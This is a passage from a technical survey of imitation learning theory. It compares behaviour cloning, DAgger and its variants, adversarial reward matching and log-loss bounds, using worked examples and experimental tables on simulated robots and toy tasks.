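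DAeQuIL, a new algorithm proposed for the third template, extends DAgger. After each round of labelling, it searches a chosen class of functions for the one that best separates the learner's actions from the expert's in the labelled states, and the learner trains against the functions from all rounds so far. Both algorithms were tested on a toy task in which a drone flies through a forest and the expert passes trees sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. DAgger learned the average of the two and flew into the first tree it met, even with expert labels. DAeQuIL used functions that rewarded swerving in either direction, and it got through the forest. The choice of what to match can therefore matter as much as the ability to ask the expert.

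### Evidence from a single demonstration

The best experimental results for reward matching come from tasks with very little expert data. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, studied TV-AIL, a method that matches the expert's distribution over states and actions. This amounts to matching every reward between −1 and 1. They tested it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to jump forward without falling. These are average return gaps over five runs, from one demonstration:

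| Horizon | Behaviour cloning | TV-AIL |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 16 |
| 500 | 571 | −6 |
| 1,000 | 2,543 | 33 |
| 2,000 | 6,241 | −32 |

Where the gap is negative, the learner did slightly better than the expert. Cloning did well at 100 steps but fell further behind as the horizon grew, while TV-AIL stayed close to the expert at every horizon. With ten demonstrations, cloning's gap at 1,000 steps fell only to 1,397.

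Xu and colleagues explain this with a class of tasks in which the expert's action always keeps the system in good states, and any other action leads to a bad state with no reward and no exit. In a two-step example with two actions, a lap starts in A or B, both good states, with equal probability. The learner has two demonstrations, and both start in A. A cloned policy therefore has to pick an action at random in B, so it errs on a quarter of all laps and loses two points each time, for an average gap of 0.5.

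A matching learner that knows the dynamics can do better because it can use later states in the demonstrations to infer which earlier action was right. If it took the wrong action in B, it would be in the bad state at the second step, which never appears in the demonstrations. The expert's action avoids this mismatch, so the learner chooses it without having seen the expert in B.

Later states reveal the right action at every step except the last, so the gap of TV-AIL on these tasks is at most of order one point for any horizon and any number of demonstrations. In a simulated task of this kind with 20 states and 1,000 steps, the gap with one demonstration was 998.9 points for cloning and 0.7 for TV-AIL.

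The class also contains the task without recovery from the previous section, where even expert queries cannot reduce the gap below order |S|H²/N. With known dynamics, reward learning reduces the gap to about one point. So on some tasks reward learning does much better than DAgger can, although it needs a model of the environment to get the full guarantee.

The result depends on actions affecting the states that follow. Xu and colleagues also describe tasks in which every state leads only to itself, so later states carry no information about earlier actions. In these tasks, TV-AIL has to solve H separate problems, and its worst-case gap is of order H√(|S|/N).

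### What the matching error leaves out

The bound εH relates a policy's performance to its matching error, but it doesn't cover how much data or computation it takes to reach that error. Swamy and colleagues assume a procedure that finds an approximate solution of the game, and they point out that finding one may be much harder for rewards than for action-values. In a tree with three actions at each of 20 steps, a reward-matching learner has to search about 3.5 billion complete paths, while a learner that matches action-values on given states considers 60 options, three at each step.

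They also assume that the demonstrations reveal the expert's averages as accurately as needed. Several of the same researchers dropped this assumption a year later, in *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation*. They proved that a learner matching the averages in N demonstrations has a gap of at most order H√(|S|/N), and that the gap can be of order H/√N even with two states, two actions and a perfect optimiser.

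In their example, each 100-step lap starts in A or B, and the expert's first action leads to either state with equal probability. From the second step on, the system stays where it is, and each step in A earns a point. Suppose that, by chance, 55 of 100 demonstrations end up in B. If a different action in B makes the system stay there, a learner can reproduce the 55 per cent by taking that action on a fifth of the laps that start in B. The learner does this because it adds a mismatch with the expert's actions at the first step but removes one at each of the other 99. It then spends 55 per cent of laps in B instead of 50, and loses about 5 points per lap on average.

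A cloned policy avoids this problem because the demonstrations almost immediately include the expert's action in both states, and copying it leaves no gap. The matching learner has the same information but treats a chance imbalance as part of the expert's behaviour. These imbalances shrink in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of demonstrations, so making the loss ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many demonstrations. This is why the bounds for reward matching contain 1/ε². The error of a cloned tabular policy shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/N.

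Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Guide Your Learner*, set the resulting bounds for tabular problems side by side and conclude that adversarial imitation needs even more data than cloning. That depends on the tolerance. For |S| = 50, H = 100 and μ = 2, their formulas give these numbers of episodes, without constants and logarithms:

| Method | Formula | Gap of 10 points | Gap of 1 point | Gap of 0.1 points |
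|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | \|S\|H²/ε | 50,000 | 500,000 | 5 million |
| Adversarial imitation | \|S\|H²/ε² | 5,000 | 500,000 | 50 million |
| DAgger | μ\|S\|H/ε | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

The bounds for cloning and reward matching cross at a tolerance of one point per lap, whatever the horizon and the number of states. Reward matching has the better guarantee when the tolerance is larger than that, and cloning when it is smaller. In this example DAgger has the best guarantee at all three tolerances, but only because mistakes can be corrected with little loss of points. If μ were 100, DAgger's bounds would equal those for cloning, and at a tolerance of 10 points reward matching would need a tenth as many episodes as either.

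## The case that demonstrations alone are enough

The bounds for behaviour cloning in the last two sections grow with H², which is the main theoretical reason for adding expert queries or a learned reward. Foster and colleagues argue that these bounds make cloning look worse than it is. They prove that the number of demonstrations cloning needs grows only in proportion to H if the expert is deterministic, the policy class contains the expert's policy, and the learner uses one policy for all steps. They also prove that no method with expert queries can improve on this for every policy class.

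### Log loss and the probability of a whole lap

Their version of cloning uses log loss. If a policy gives probability p to the action the expert took, its loss on that action is log(1/p). This is 0.69 for p = 0.5, 4.6 for p = 0.01, and infinite for an action the policy never takes. The learner picks the policy with the smallest total loss over all steps of all demonstrations. Developers train language models on text with the same loss, treating the next token (a word or part of a word) as the action.

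The probability that a policy produces a particular lap is the product of the probabilities of the starting state, each action, and each next state given the action. Only the action probabilities depend on the policy, so minimising the total log loss is the same as maximising the probability of the recorded laps. This is maximum likelihood estimation, and the learner can do it without knowing the dynamics.

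Standard theory shows how fast maximum likelihood approaches the true distribution, measured in Hellinger distance. For two policies that produce each possible lap with probabilities P and Q, the squared distance is

D² = Σ (√P − √Q)², summed over all possible laps.

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no lap in common. On the fork from the earlier sections, the expert always turns left and the learner turns right on one lap in ten, so D² = (1 − √0.9)² + (0 − √0.1)² = 0.103. With n demonstrations and confidence 1 − δ, log-loss cloning achieves

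D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n.

The horizon doesn't appear here, because each demonstration counts as one draw from the distribution over laps, however long the lap is.

### From the distance to the return gap

The second half of the proof uses the probability ρ that the learner and the expert disagree at least once during a lap. Let R be the largest possible total reward for a lap, which is H if each step can earn one point. Three facts connect ρ to the return gap when the expert is deterministic:

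1. The gap is at most Rρ. Laps without a disagreement earn the same for both policies, and on any other lap the learner loses at most R.
2. ρ is the same whichever policy drives. Until the first disagreement both policies take the same actions, so a lap with no disagreement is equally likely under either.
3. ρ is at most 4D².

The second fact removes the difficulty with covariate shift. An error rate per step can change when the learner takes over from the expert, but the probability of a lap without any error can't. Together with the likelihood bound, the three facts give

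J(E) − J(π) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

The older bound, H²ε, is still correct. It uses ε, which measures errors per step, whereas Rρ uses ρ, which measures errors per lap. On the fork, ε is 0.001 and ρ is 0.1, and both bounds equal 10 points. The results differ in how much data they require to make the error small. In the older argument, n demonstrations guarantee that ε is at most about log(|Π|/δ)/n. The same n demonstrations also guarantee this limit for ρ, which is a stronger guarantee because ρ can be up to H times as large as ε.

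The ten turning rules from the first section show the size of the difference. The counting argument used there also works when each example is a whole lap. With 95 per cent confidence, any rule that fits all n demonstrations has ρ of at most log(200)/n, or 5.3/n. If H = 100 and each step can earn a point, the gap is at most 530/n, so 530 demonstrations guarantee a gap of at most one point. If 5.3/n instead bounds the error per step, the quadratic formula gives 53,000/n, and the same guarantee requires 53,000 demonstrations. With the constants of the general theorem, the figure of 530 rises to about 4,800.

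This calculation does not use log loss. Foster and his co-authors point out that counting errors works equally well if every policy in the class is deterministic and one of them is the expert's, since the best candidate then makes no errors on the recorded laps. Log loss matters when policies are random or when training stops short of the optimum. An excess of e in the error count can lower the learner's score by RHe points, while an excess of e in the log loss lowers it by only about Re. Part of that difference again comes from the units, because the count is an average per step and the log loss is a total per lap.

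### One rule for every step, or a rule for each

The new bound is consistent with the tabular lower bound of |S|H²/N by Rajaraman and colleagues, which applies to every offline learner. Their result allows the expert to follow a different rule at each step, so each policy in Π needs a separate table for each of the H steps. With |A| actions, one table adds |S| log|A| to log|Π|, and H tables add H times as much. This accounts for the extra factor of H in the lower bound.

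DAgger is better suited to policies with a separate rule for each step. Foster and colleagues analyse a version with log loss and bound its gap by μ Σₕ log|Πₕ| / n, up to constants and confidence terms, where Πₕ is the set of rules the class allows at step h. The table gives the number of episodes needed for a gap of one point with 50 states, three actions, H = 100 and μ = 2, again ignoring constants and confidence terms.

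| Policy class | Log-loss cloning | DAgger with log loss |
|---|---|---|
| One rule shared by all steps | 5,500 | 11,000 |
| A separate rule for each step | 549,000 | 11,000 |

The known advantage of expert queries appears only in the second row. Foster and his co-authors note that virtually all experiments on imitation learning use one network for every step, as a language model does for every token. The first row doesn't show that cloning is better than DAgger, since they consider the factor of H in DAgger's bound spurious for shared rules.

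### Experts who act at random

If the expert sometimes chooses at random, the learner has to match frequencies, which are harder to learn. Suppose the expert turns left at the fork on half of all laps, and one branch earns 100 points, but the learner doesn't know which. In 100 demonstrations, the number of left turns will typically differ from 50 by about five. A learner that copies the observed frequency will then earn about 5 points too many or too few per lap on average.

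The general bound replaces R with a variance in its main term. For each step, take the squared difference between the value of the expert's actual action and the average value of its choices in that state. The sum of these over a lap, averaged over laps, is σ². Up to constants, the gap of log-loss cloning is at most

√(σ² log(|Π|/δ) / n) + R log(n) log(|Π|/δ) / n.

For the random fork, σ² is 50² = 2,500, and √(σ²/n) with n = 100 gives the same 5 points. For a deterministic expert, σ² is zero, so only the second term remains.

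The variance σ² is at most R², and also at most H times the square of the largest amount by which one action can raise or lower the expert's expected return. If that amount is 2 points and H = 100, σ² is at most 400 instead of 10,000. For the ten turning rules and a tolerance of 0.1 points, the main term is then about 212,000 demonstrations, compared with 5.3 million in the worst case. Learning from a deterministic expert requires about 5,300.

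Rajaraman and colleagues had obtained a rate close to 1/N for random experts in tabular problems, but their result is an average over possible datasets. At the fork, chance surpluses and shortfalls cancel in that average, although a learner trained on any one dataset is usually off by some points. Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a gap of order √(σ²/n) occurs with probability at least 1/8, whether or not the learner can query the expert.

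### Where expert queries cannot help, and where they can

For deterministic experts, the lower bound on the expected gap is cH/n, where c is a fixed constant. For every n and H, there is an environment with two states and two actions, and two candidate experts, each paired with a reward function, such that any algorithm using n episodes has an expected gap of at least cH/n for one of the two experts. The bound holds even when the learner can query the expert and knows the dynamics, and when μ = 1, so it applies to reward learning as well as DAgger.

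In the proof, each episode starts in a rare state with probability 1/(56n) and, if it does, stays there. In that state, one candidate expert always takes the first action and the other always takes the second, and only the true expert's action earns points. The learner will probably never see the rare state in n episodes, so it has to guess which action is right, and a wrong guess loses a point at every step. Mistakes are easy to correct in this example, but querying the expert doesn't help with a state the learner never reaches. The constant c is 1/448.

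The result concerns the worst-case policy class, so it rules out an algorithm with a better guarantee for every class, but not one with a better guarantee for a particular class. It also measures sample complexity in episodes. A variant of the result that counts only episodes in which the learner queries the expert gives the same conclusion up to a logarithmic factor, but a later reply counts individual labels instead.

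Besides separate rules for each step, Foster and his co-authors describe three situations in which interaction with the expert does help:

- **A complicated choice that is easy to repair.** In a two-step task, the expert's first action follows a very complex random rule, but its second action corrects any first action in a simple way. DAgger can ignore the first rule and learn the correction from a handful of episodes. An offline learner restricted to policies in the class needs a number of demonstrations proportional to log|Π|.
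- **Feedback on values.** In a similar two-step task, an expert who reveals the value of each action in the states the learner reaches makes the problem easy. The same information about recorded states doesn't help, and neither do ordinary action labels.
- **Deliberate exploration.** The rare-state example becomes easy if it includes an extra state where the expert's action reveals which candidate it is. The expert never goes there, so the demonstrations don't show it. DAgger doesn't go there either, because it only follows policies that resemble the expert's. A learner that visits the state on purpose can identify the expert from one label.

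The researchers call the first and third examples "somewhat contrived", but the examples show that recovery from mistakes, which μ measures, is only one way that queries can save data.

### Experiments with longer horizons

Foster and his co-authors tested whether cloning gets worse as the horizon H grows. They scaled the rewards so that the expert earned at most 1 per episode at any H. With this scaling, the theory gives a bound that doesn't depend on H. The learner's network had the same architecture as the expert's, so the policy class contained the expert.

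Researchers increased the horizon (the episode length) from 50 to 500 steps in Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and in the Atari game BeamRider. For a given number of demonstrations, the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's hardly changed in Walker2d and shrank slightly in BeamRider. They suggest that longer episodes help because each one contains more examples of the same decision rule.

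The language experiment used strings of brackets. A small six-layer transformer with the GPT-2 architecture learned to close all open brackets in the right order, and a second one learned from its output. Here the gap did grow with the length of the string. The researchers attribute this to longer strings requiring a more complex policy, and so a larger log|Π|. As a check, they measured the size of the expert network's weights, which also grew with length. That fits their explanation, but weight size is only a rough proxy for the complexity of a policy class. In a simple driving game with obstacles, both the gap and the weights grew only a little.

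Log loss did about as well as squared error for the walker and in the driving game, so these tests don't show a practical benefit from changing the loss. None of the tests included DAgger or a reward-learning method. Their results also differ from the Hopper results of Xu and colleagues, where policies cloned from a single demonstration fell further behind as the horizon grew. The new bound guarantees nothing in that case, because it is larger than R when n = 1.

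For language models, the theory implies that the length of an answer doesn't by itself make errors compound, provided the reward for the whole answer is bounded and the model is close to its source in Hellinger distance. Foster and colleagues therefore expect that errors grow in practice because the model doesn't get close enough to its source, for example due to its architecture or optimiser, and not because of next-token prediction itself.

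### When actions are continuous

The guarantee depends on two conditions that practical systems may not meet. The first is realizability, because the factor of H can return if every policy in the class makes some errors per step. The second is that the learner can reproduce the expert's actions exactly, which is usually impossible if the actions are continuous.

Suppose a learner's steering differs from the expert's by 0.001 in every state. The kart may drive almost perfectly, but the two policies never choose the same action, so ρ is 1 and the bound allows the learner to lose every point. More data doesn't help. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, consider a learner fitting a smooth function of one variable from n exact examples. The typical error falls to about 1/n, but in the worst case the prediction is almost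 never exactly right, however large n is.

A useful guarantee therefore has to measure how far apart the actions are, and it needs an assumption about what small differences do to later states. Control theorists use stability for this. Foster and colleagues cite work by Tu and co-authors from 2022, among others, that adds techniques for ensuring stability to cloning. In the strong form that Simchowitz and colleagues use, the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially. For two runs from the same starting state, the distance between the states at step t + 1 is at most

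Σₖ C λ^(t−k) × (distance between the two actions at step k), for k from 1 to t, with λ below 1.

If C = 1 and λ = ½, actions that differ by 0.01 at every step can move the states at most 0.02 apart. But a learner chooses its actions in response to the state, so a small displacement changes its later actions, and the difference in actions may not stay at 0.01.

Imitation can fail when the learner doesn't know which way a kart's steering is wired. Without steering, the kart's distance d from the centre line halves at every step. The expert steers back by 0.8d, so the distance becomes 0.5d − 0.8d = −0.3d and the kart settles faster. If the steering is wired the other way round, the same policy gives 0.5d + 0.8d = 1.3d, and an error of one millimetre grows to 2.6 metres in 30 steps. The expert for that kart would steer in the opposite direction. Each kart is stable without steering and with its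 own expert's policy, but unstable with the other's. The learner can't determine the wiring from demonstrations that stay exactly on the centre line.

In this small example the learner could just leave the wheel alone. Simchowitz and his co-authors build a higher-dimensional system in which doing nothing would contradict the demonstrations. They consider "simple" policies, which respond smoothly to the current state and may add noise that doesn't depend on it. The learner can make its error on the expert's states as small as supervised learning allows, but in the worst case its loss when it acts over H steps is at least a constant times 1.05^H times that error, up to a ceiling set by the policy's smoothness. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

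This lower bound applies to every algorithm that has only demonstrations and returns a simple policy, including reward learning without rollouts. It doesn't apply when the dynamics are known, because the learner can then search only among policies that keep the actual system stable, though the search may be slow. If the dynamics are unstable, exponential growth is unavoidable for any offline learner, whatever kind of policy it returns. So for continuous control there is still a reason to want more than demonstrations.

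The bound for stable systems need not hold for more complex policies. In a simulation of the difficult system, ordinary cloning with squared error drifted badly. A diffusion policy, which produces actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, did better, and it improved further when it committed to four or eight actions at a time. Applying no control still gave smaller final errors than any learned policy. The system is a worst case, and errors did not grow this way in Walker2d, which also has continuous actions. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain cloning avoids the problem if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states around the expert's path.

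Another approach is to round the actions to a finite set, so that log loss works again. Many robot systems do this in order to use the same networks as language models. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, asked when the rounding errors stay under control. They assume that the system is stable under the expert and that the learner's policies are smooth in a probabilistic sense: in two nearby states, a policy must choose the same action with high probability. If the rounding error is q on average, the gap for a random expert is then at most of order

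H √(log(|Π|/δ) / n) + H²q.

For H = 100 and q = 0.001, the second term is 10 points, ignoring constants, and more demonstrations don't reduce it. Cao and Xie lower it to Hq, or 0.1 points, by also fitting a model of the dynamics to the demonstrations. The learner simulates a complete run in this model, then takes the same actions in the real environment without looking at the real states. This method doesn't need smooth policies, but the class of models must contain the true dynamics, and its size adds to the number of demonstrations needed.

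Rounding makes a deterministic expert's action jump at the edge of each bin, so the expert can't meet the smoothness condition unless its action is constant over whole regions. Cao and Xie therefore use a weaker condition that ignores small jumps. Evenly spaced bins can satisfy it because nearby actions fall into the same bin or a neighbouring one, but a rounding scheme learned from data may send two nearby actions to very different values. In one of their examples, such a scheme has a tiny average error on the expert's states, yet the learner loses a constant fraction of all points, even with unlimited data and a stable system.

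## Counting single labels instead of whole demonstrations

Foster and colleagues count episodes in their lower bound for expert queries, so an episode in which the expert labels one state counts the same as one in which the expert labels a thousand. Li and Zhang count single labels instead. They keep the other main assumptions, that the expert is deterministic and its policy is in the learner's class, and prove that a version of DAgger has a better guarantee than cloning if mistakes are easy to correct.

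### One label per rollout

Their algorithm, STAGGER (state-wise DAgger), gives each of the B policies in the class an equal weight at the start and then repeats three steps N times:

1. The learner drives a lap. At every step it draws a policy at random according to the weights and takes that policy's action.
2. The program picks one of the lap's H states at random, and the expert labels it.
3. The program multiplies each policy's weight by the probability that the policy gave to the expert's action, and rescales the weights to add up to one.

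A deterministic policy loses all its weight the first time it contradicts a label. Before each lap, the finished learner picks one of the N rounds at random and drives as it did in that round.

To prove this, let pₙ be the probability that the learner gave to the expert's label in round n. The product of all the pₙ is at least 1/B, because the expert's policy starts with a weight of 1/B and predicts every label with certainty. The total log loss, Σ log(1/pₙ), is therefore at most log B. Since log(1/p) is never less than 1 − p, the learner's chances of disagreeing with the expert, 1 − pₙ, also add up to at most log B. For the ten turning rules, log B is 2.3, so the expected number of disagreements on labelled states is at most 2.3, however long the training lasts.

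Each labelled state is a random state from the learner's own lap. Averaged over the rounds, the learner's error rate on its own states is thus at most log B/N in expectation. Multiplying by H steps per lap and by μ points per mistake gives

J(E) − J(π) ≤ μH log B / N.

A guarantee with confidence 1 − δ adds 2 log(1/δ) to log B.

The learner updates after every label, so it collects the next label with a slightly better policy. If the expert labels a whole lap at once, all H labels are collected with a policy that has not yet learned from any of them. Li and Zhang attribute an extra factor of H in the number of labels to this delay. They also analyse a whole-lap version, TRAGGER. Its gap after N labelled laps is at most 2R log B/N plus a confidence term, where R is again the largest possible reward for a lap. This matches cloning up to a constant, even if mistakes are irreversible.

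### When a queried label is worth its price

A queried label costs C times as much as a recorded state-action pair, so the budget for N labels would cover CN recorded pairs, or CN/H demonstrations. With that many demonstrations, the bound for cloning is RH log B/(CN), which is R/(μC) times the bound for STAGGER. STAGGER therefore has the better guarantee if C is below R/μ. Because the bound for cloning leaves out constants, Li and Zhang claim an advantage for STAGGER only when C is well below R/μ.

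For a lap with H = R = 1,000, μ = 5, log B = 10 and a tolerance of 10 points, STAGGER needs 5,000 labels and cloning needs 1,000 demonstrations, which contain a million recorded pairs. These figures omit constants and confidence terms. The kart's driver makes five decisions a second, so a recorded pair takes 0.2 seconds of the driver's time. If a label takes ten times as long, STAGGER takes as much of the driver's time as 50,000 recorded pairs, compared with a million for cloning. The totals are equal at C = 200, so querying has the better guarantee as long as a label takes less than 40 seconds. If one mistake can forfeit the whole lap, μ is 1,000 and the totals are equal at C = 1, so querying has no advantage when a label takes longer than a recorded pair.

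Some of the saving comes from counting every label in a demonstration. In the rare-state example behind the lower bound of Foster and colleagues, the system never leaves its first state, so a demonstration contains H copies of the same state-action pair, and one label is as informative as all H. An offline learner that could request just one pair from each demonstration would save as much in this example as STAGGER does. Li and Zhang also leave open how many labels are necessary for general tasks, policy classes and values of μ.

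### Starting from demonstrations

Many projects already have some recordings. WARM-STAGGER first discards every policy that contradicts a demonstration and then runs STAGGER on the rest. Up to constants, its gap is at most the smaller of

R log B̃ / N_off and μH log B′ / N,

where N_off is the number of demonstrations and B′ the number of policies left after the first stage. B̃ counts the policies that the learner could assemble by using a different member of the class at each step, and it can be as large as B to the power H. The first term can therefore be H times worse than the bound for cloning on the same demonstrations, though Li and Zhang suspect that a better proof would remove this factor.

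The bound only promises that the mixture of data does not do much worse than either source alone. To show that it can do much better, they constructed a task with four kinds of state:

- **Cliff edge.** The expert usually stays on the edge and moves to the slope about eight times per lap. Any other action leads over the cliff, where the lap earns nothing more.
- **Safe slope.** There are at least 160 times as many slope states as edge states. The expert's action leads back to the edge, and any other leads to the rest area.
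- **Rest area.** This is a single state that the expert never visits. One action leads back to the edge, and the learner is stuck until it finds that action.
- **Bottom of the cliff.** No action leads out.

The learner copies the expert in labelled states and acts at random elsewhere. There are at least ten times as many actions as steps, so a random action is rarely right. Behavior cloning never gets labels from the rest area, so it has to learn most of the slope states to avoid getting stuck there. STAGGER has a cold-start problem. Its early policies fall off the edge almost immediately, so a state picked at random from one of their episodes is nearly always the bottom of the cliff.

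Their proof shows that with H = 1,000, 200 edge states and 32,000 slope states, cloning needs at least 200 demonstrations, or 200,000 recorded pairs, for a better than even chance of losing less than half the points. STAGGER needs more than 16,000 labels for the same chance. In the same setting, WARM-STAGGER has at least an even chance of matching the expert's return after two demonstrations and three labels. The demonstrations show the whole edge, so the labels only have to include the rest area.

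They also simulated a smaller version with 100 steps, 200 edge states and 1,000 slope states. Cloning still did badly when its data covered about 80 per cent of the slope. WARM-STAGGER clearly beat both methods that used a single source of data when it started with 800 recorded pairs, but with only 200 pairs it first had to explore the edge.

### Experiments at equal numbers of labels

Li and Zhang compared the methods on four simulated robots, Hopper, Ant, HalfCheetah and Walker2D, with episodes of 1,000 steps and ten runs per method. The experts were trained neural networks, and the learners had the same architecture. Cloning received consecutive state-action pairs from each recorded demonstration, while STAGGER received one label per rollout. With equal numbers of labels, STAGGER performed better and more steadily, though its lead was small on Ant and Hopper. On several tasks, it matched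 or beat cloning while using half as many labels.

The tests of WARM-STAGGER used a budget equivalent to 400 recorded pairs for Hopper and Ant and 1,200 for the other two robots, with an eighth, a quarter or a half of it allotted to recordings. At C = 1, WARM-STAGGER did about as well as STAGGER, and better on Ant. At C = 2, it beat either source alone on all four robots when a suitable share of the budget went to recordings.

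If the expert completes its episodes, a budget of 400 consecutive pairs covers less than half of one demonstration, whereas 400 queried labels come from 400 different rollouts. Some of STAGGER's lead may come from this more varied data rather than from seeing the learner's own mistakes. The trends were similar with budgets of 2,000 and 4,000, but those are still only two and four demonstrations. The robots' actions are also continuous, while the theorems assume discrete ones.

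A larger test points the same way. Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026), in *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, trained a robot arm to push objects aside until it could grasp a target. The expert was a program that knew the position of every object, including those hidden from the learner by the arm. These are success rates in 511 simulated scenes:

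| Training data | Labels | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's states only | 26,373 | 66.7% |
| Learner's states only | 26,373 | 87.8% |
| Both, after one round of DAgger | 57,125 | 87.1% |
| Expert's states only | 111,555 | 78.8% |
| Both, after three rounds of DAgger | 111,555 | 90.7% |

The recordings here came from thousands of scenes, so lack of variety is a less likely explanation. One round of DAgger did better than cloning did with almost twice as many labels. A DAgger label was therefore worth buying even at a somewhat higher price than a recorded pair, though the experiment doesn't show how much higher.

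Few studies measure how much effort people's labels take. In *VR-DAgger*, Zurbrügg, Portela and colleagues (2026) timed operators who controlled a simulated robot hand through a virtual-reality headset. After a failed attempt, the program showed the operator three two-second clips in which the policy had been most uncertain. The operator chose one and took over from that point. Such a correction took 9.7 to 12.5 seconds on average, depending on the task, 0.7 to 2.3 seconds longer than a complete demonstration. Operators who had to watch whole attempts to find the mistake needed 17.4 to 20.5 seconds.

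By these figures, a correction takes at most about a third more effort than a demonstration if a program finds the right moment, and roughly twice as much if the operator has to find it. But a correction contains many actions in a row, so the ratio could be higher for an isolated label. With 150 samples in total, replacing 100 of the demonstrations with corrections raised success at placing a pan on a burner from 50 to 72 per cent. It made little difference on two easier tasks, opening a drawer and turning a valve, unless the starting positions were harder than in training.

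### Choosing which states to label

STAGGER picks states at random, so it may request labels that the learner could have predicted. Other methods query the expert only in selected states. EnsembleDAgger trains several policies and measures how much they disagree. ThriftyDAgger also estimates the risk of failure and aims to query the expert in a fixed share of states. In ASkDAgger (Luijkx, Ajanovic and Ferranti, 2025), an uncertain learner shows the teacher its planned action, which becomes training data once the teacher approves or corrects it.

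Disagreement between policies can be a poor guide if several actions are equally good, because it may then stay high however many labels the learner has. Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, instead measure how unfamiliar a state is by its distance to the fifth-nearest labelled state. Their method, CRSAIL, works as follows:

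1. A cloned policy drives some laps, and the program computes the distance for every state it visits.
2. The program sets a threshold that a chosen share of these distances exceed, such as 93 per cent.
3. In training, the learner completes an episode, and the expert then labels the states whose distance exceeds the threshold.

The query rate starts high, then falls as labelled states accumulate because the threshold stays fixed. Conformal prediction, the statistical method behind step 2, would guarantee the initial rate if later states resembled those in step 1. They don't, because the policy keeps changing, so the chosen share can only be used to request more or fewer labels.

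Firouzkouhi and colleagues tested CRSAIL on three simulated tasks: balancing a double pendulum, pushing a cylinder to a target with a robot arm, and Hopper. The first figure in each cell is the number of queries until the learner reached 95 per cent of the expert's return, and the second is the total number of queries during training. Both are averages over five starting dataset sizes, with five runs each.

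| Method | Double pendulum | Pusher | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 2,322 / 15,554 | 488 / 2,000 | 3,714 / 10,194 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 796 / 1,557 | 298 / 1,083 | 2,129 / 8,790 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 364 / 1,519 | 884 / 1,291 | 1,505 / 2,816 |
| CRSAIL | 252 / 545 | 219 / 565 | 2,338 / 3,738 |

CRSAIL used the fewest queries on the first two tasks. The first figures leave out runs that never reached the target, which makes ThriftyDAgger look better than it was on Pusher, where 8 of its 25 runs failed. On Hopper, ThriftyDAgger needed fewer queries than CRSAIL, but three of its runs failed, compared with one for CRSAIL. The Hopper expert itself fell after a few hops, so its recordings included failures, and a state that resembled the recordings was not necessarily safe.

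The largest savings come from how the experiment counts queries. DAgger labels every state until training ends, so its totals include thousands of queries made after the learner has reached the target. On the pendulum, CRSAIL used 96 per cent fewer queries than DAgger in total, but 89 per cent fewer to reach the target. The saving in queries needed to reach the target was 55 per cent on Pusher and 37 per cent on Hopper.

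The tasks are small, the experts were trained programs, and every run started with at least 1,000 recorded pairs that the table doesn't count. The experiments also didn't include a comparison with cloning on an equal number of extra recordings. The results therefore show that many of the labels DAgger collects are unnecessary, but not how the remaining labels compare with demonstrations.

### Paying for rollouts

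Li and Zhang assign no cost to rollouts, but STAGGER needs a complete rollout for every label. In the worked case, its 5,000 labels require five million steps by the learner. If each of these steps costs c times as much as a recorded pair, the total cost per label is C + cH, and STAGGER has the better guarantee only if this sum is below R/μ. With C = 10, c must be below 0.19.

In a simulator, c may be close to zero. *Dr. Grasp-RL*, a 2026 project on grasping with a robot hand, used a trained network as the teacher and collected 70.6 million further state transitions over 33 rounds of DAgger. On a physical robot, someone has to set up the scene and reset it after each failure. Zurbrügg and colleagues say this often takes up most of the collection time. Labelling several states per rollout would reduce the number of rollouts needed. Li and Zhang report that batches of 50 gave comparable results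 in their earlier work, and at that rate 5,000 labels would take 100 rollouts.

Reward learning requests no labels, but its expert data also come as whole demonstrations, which count as H units each. With C = 10 and rollouts counted as zero, STAGGER's labels in the worked case add up to as many units as 50 demonstrations, so reward learning uses fewer units only if it needs fewer than 50 demonstrations. If rollouts count toward the total, the number it uses matters as well. Li and Zhang leave reward learning out of their comparison because it relies on extensive interaction and a class of candidate rewards. Whether 50 demonstrations would be enough depends largely on how rich that class is.

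## What a small class of rewards can and cannot replace

The guarantees for behaviour cloning and DAgger depend on log|Π|, so they are useful only if the expert's policy belongs to a class that is not too rich. The reward behind the expert's behaviour may be much simpler than the policy. In single-step tasks, a learner that knows the true reward lies in a small class R can do without a small policy class, and log|R| can replace log|Π| in the guarantee. With two steps, this can fail even if the learner knows the reward exactly and can query the expert.

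### Questions with many correct answers

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks in which the learner sees a question, gives one complete answer and earns a hidden reward between 0 and 1. The horizon is 1, so there are no dynamics to learn, and each demonstration is one question with the expert's answer. A mathematics problem can have millions of correct solutions that differ in method, wording and punctuation, but the learner has to produce only one of them.

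Suppose an exam draws on 100 questions with ten correct answers each. The mark scheme is a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for any other, and it fully determines the result. Experts with full marks can behave very differently. If an expert always gives the same answer to the same question, there are 10^100 possible experts, and log|Π| is 230. If an expert may also choose among several correct answers with equal probability, there are 1,023^100, and log|Π| is 693. Both logarithms grow in proportion to the number of questions. If the learner knows that the mark scheme is one of 1,000 candidates, log|R| is 6.9 for any number of questions.

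Joshi and colleagues find it more plausible to assume a small reward class than a small policy class, because the first assumption requires a model of what makes a solution correct, while the second requires a model of how particular people write their solutions.

### Two ways for maximum likelihood to fail

Cloning with log loss needs a policy class, and a set of candidate mark schemes gives two natural choices. The larger class contains every policy that gets full marks under at least one candidate. The smaller contains one policy per candidate, which chooses uniformly at random among the answers that candidate accepts. Joshi and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood can fail with either class, even when there are only two candidates.

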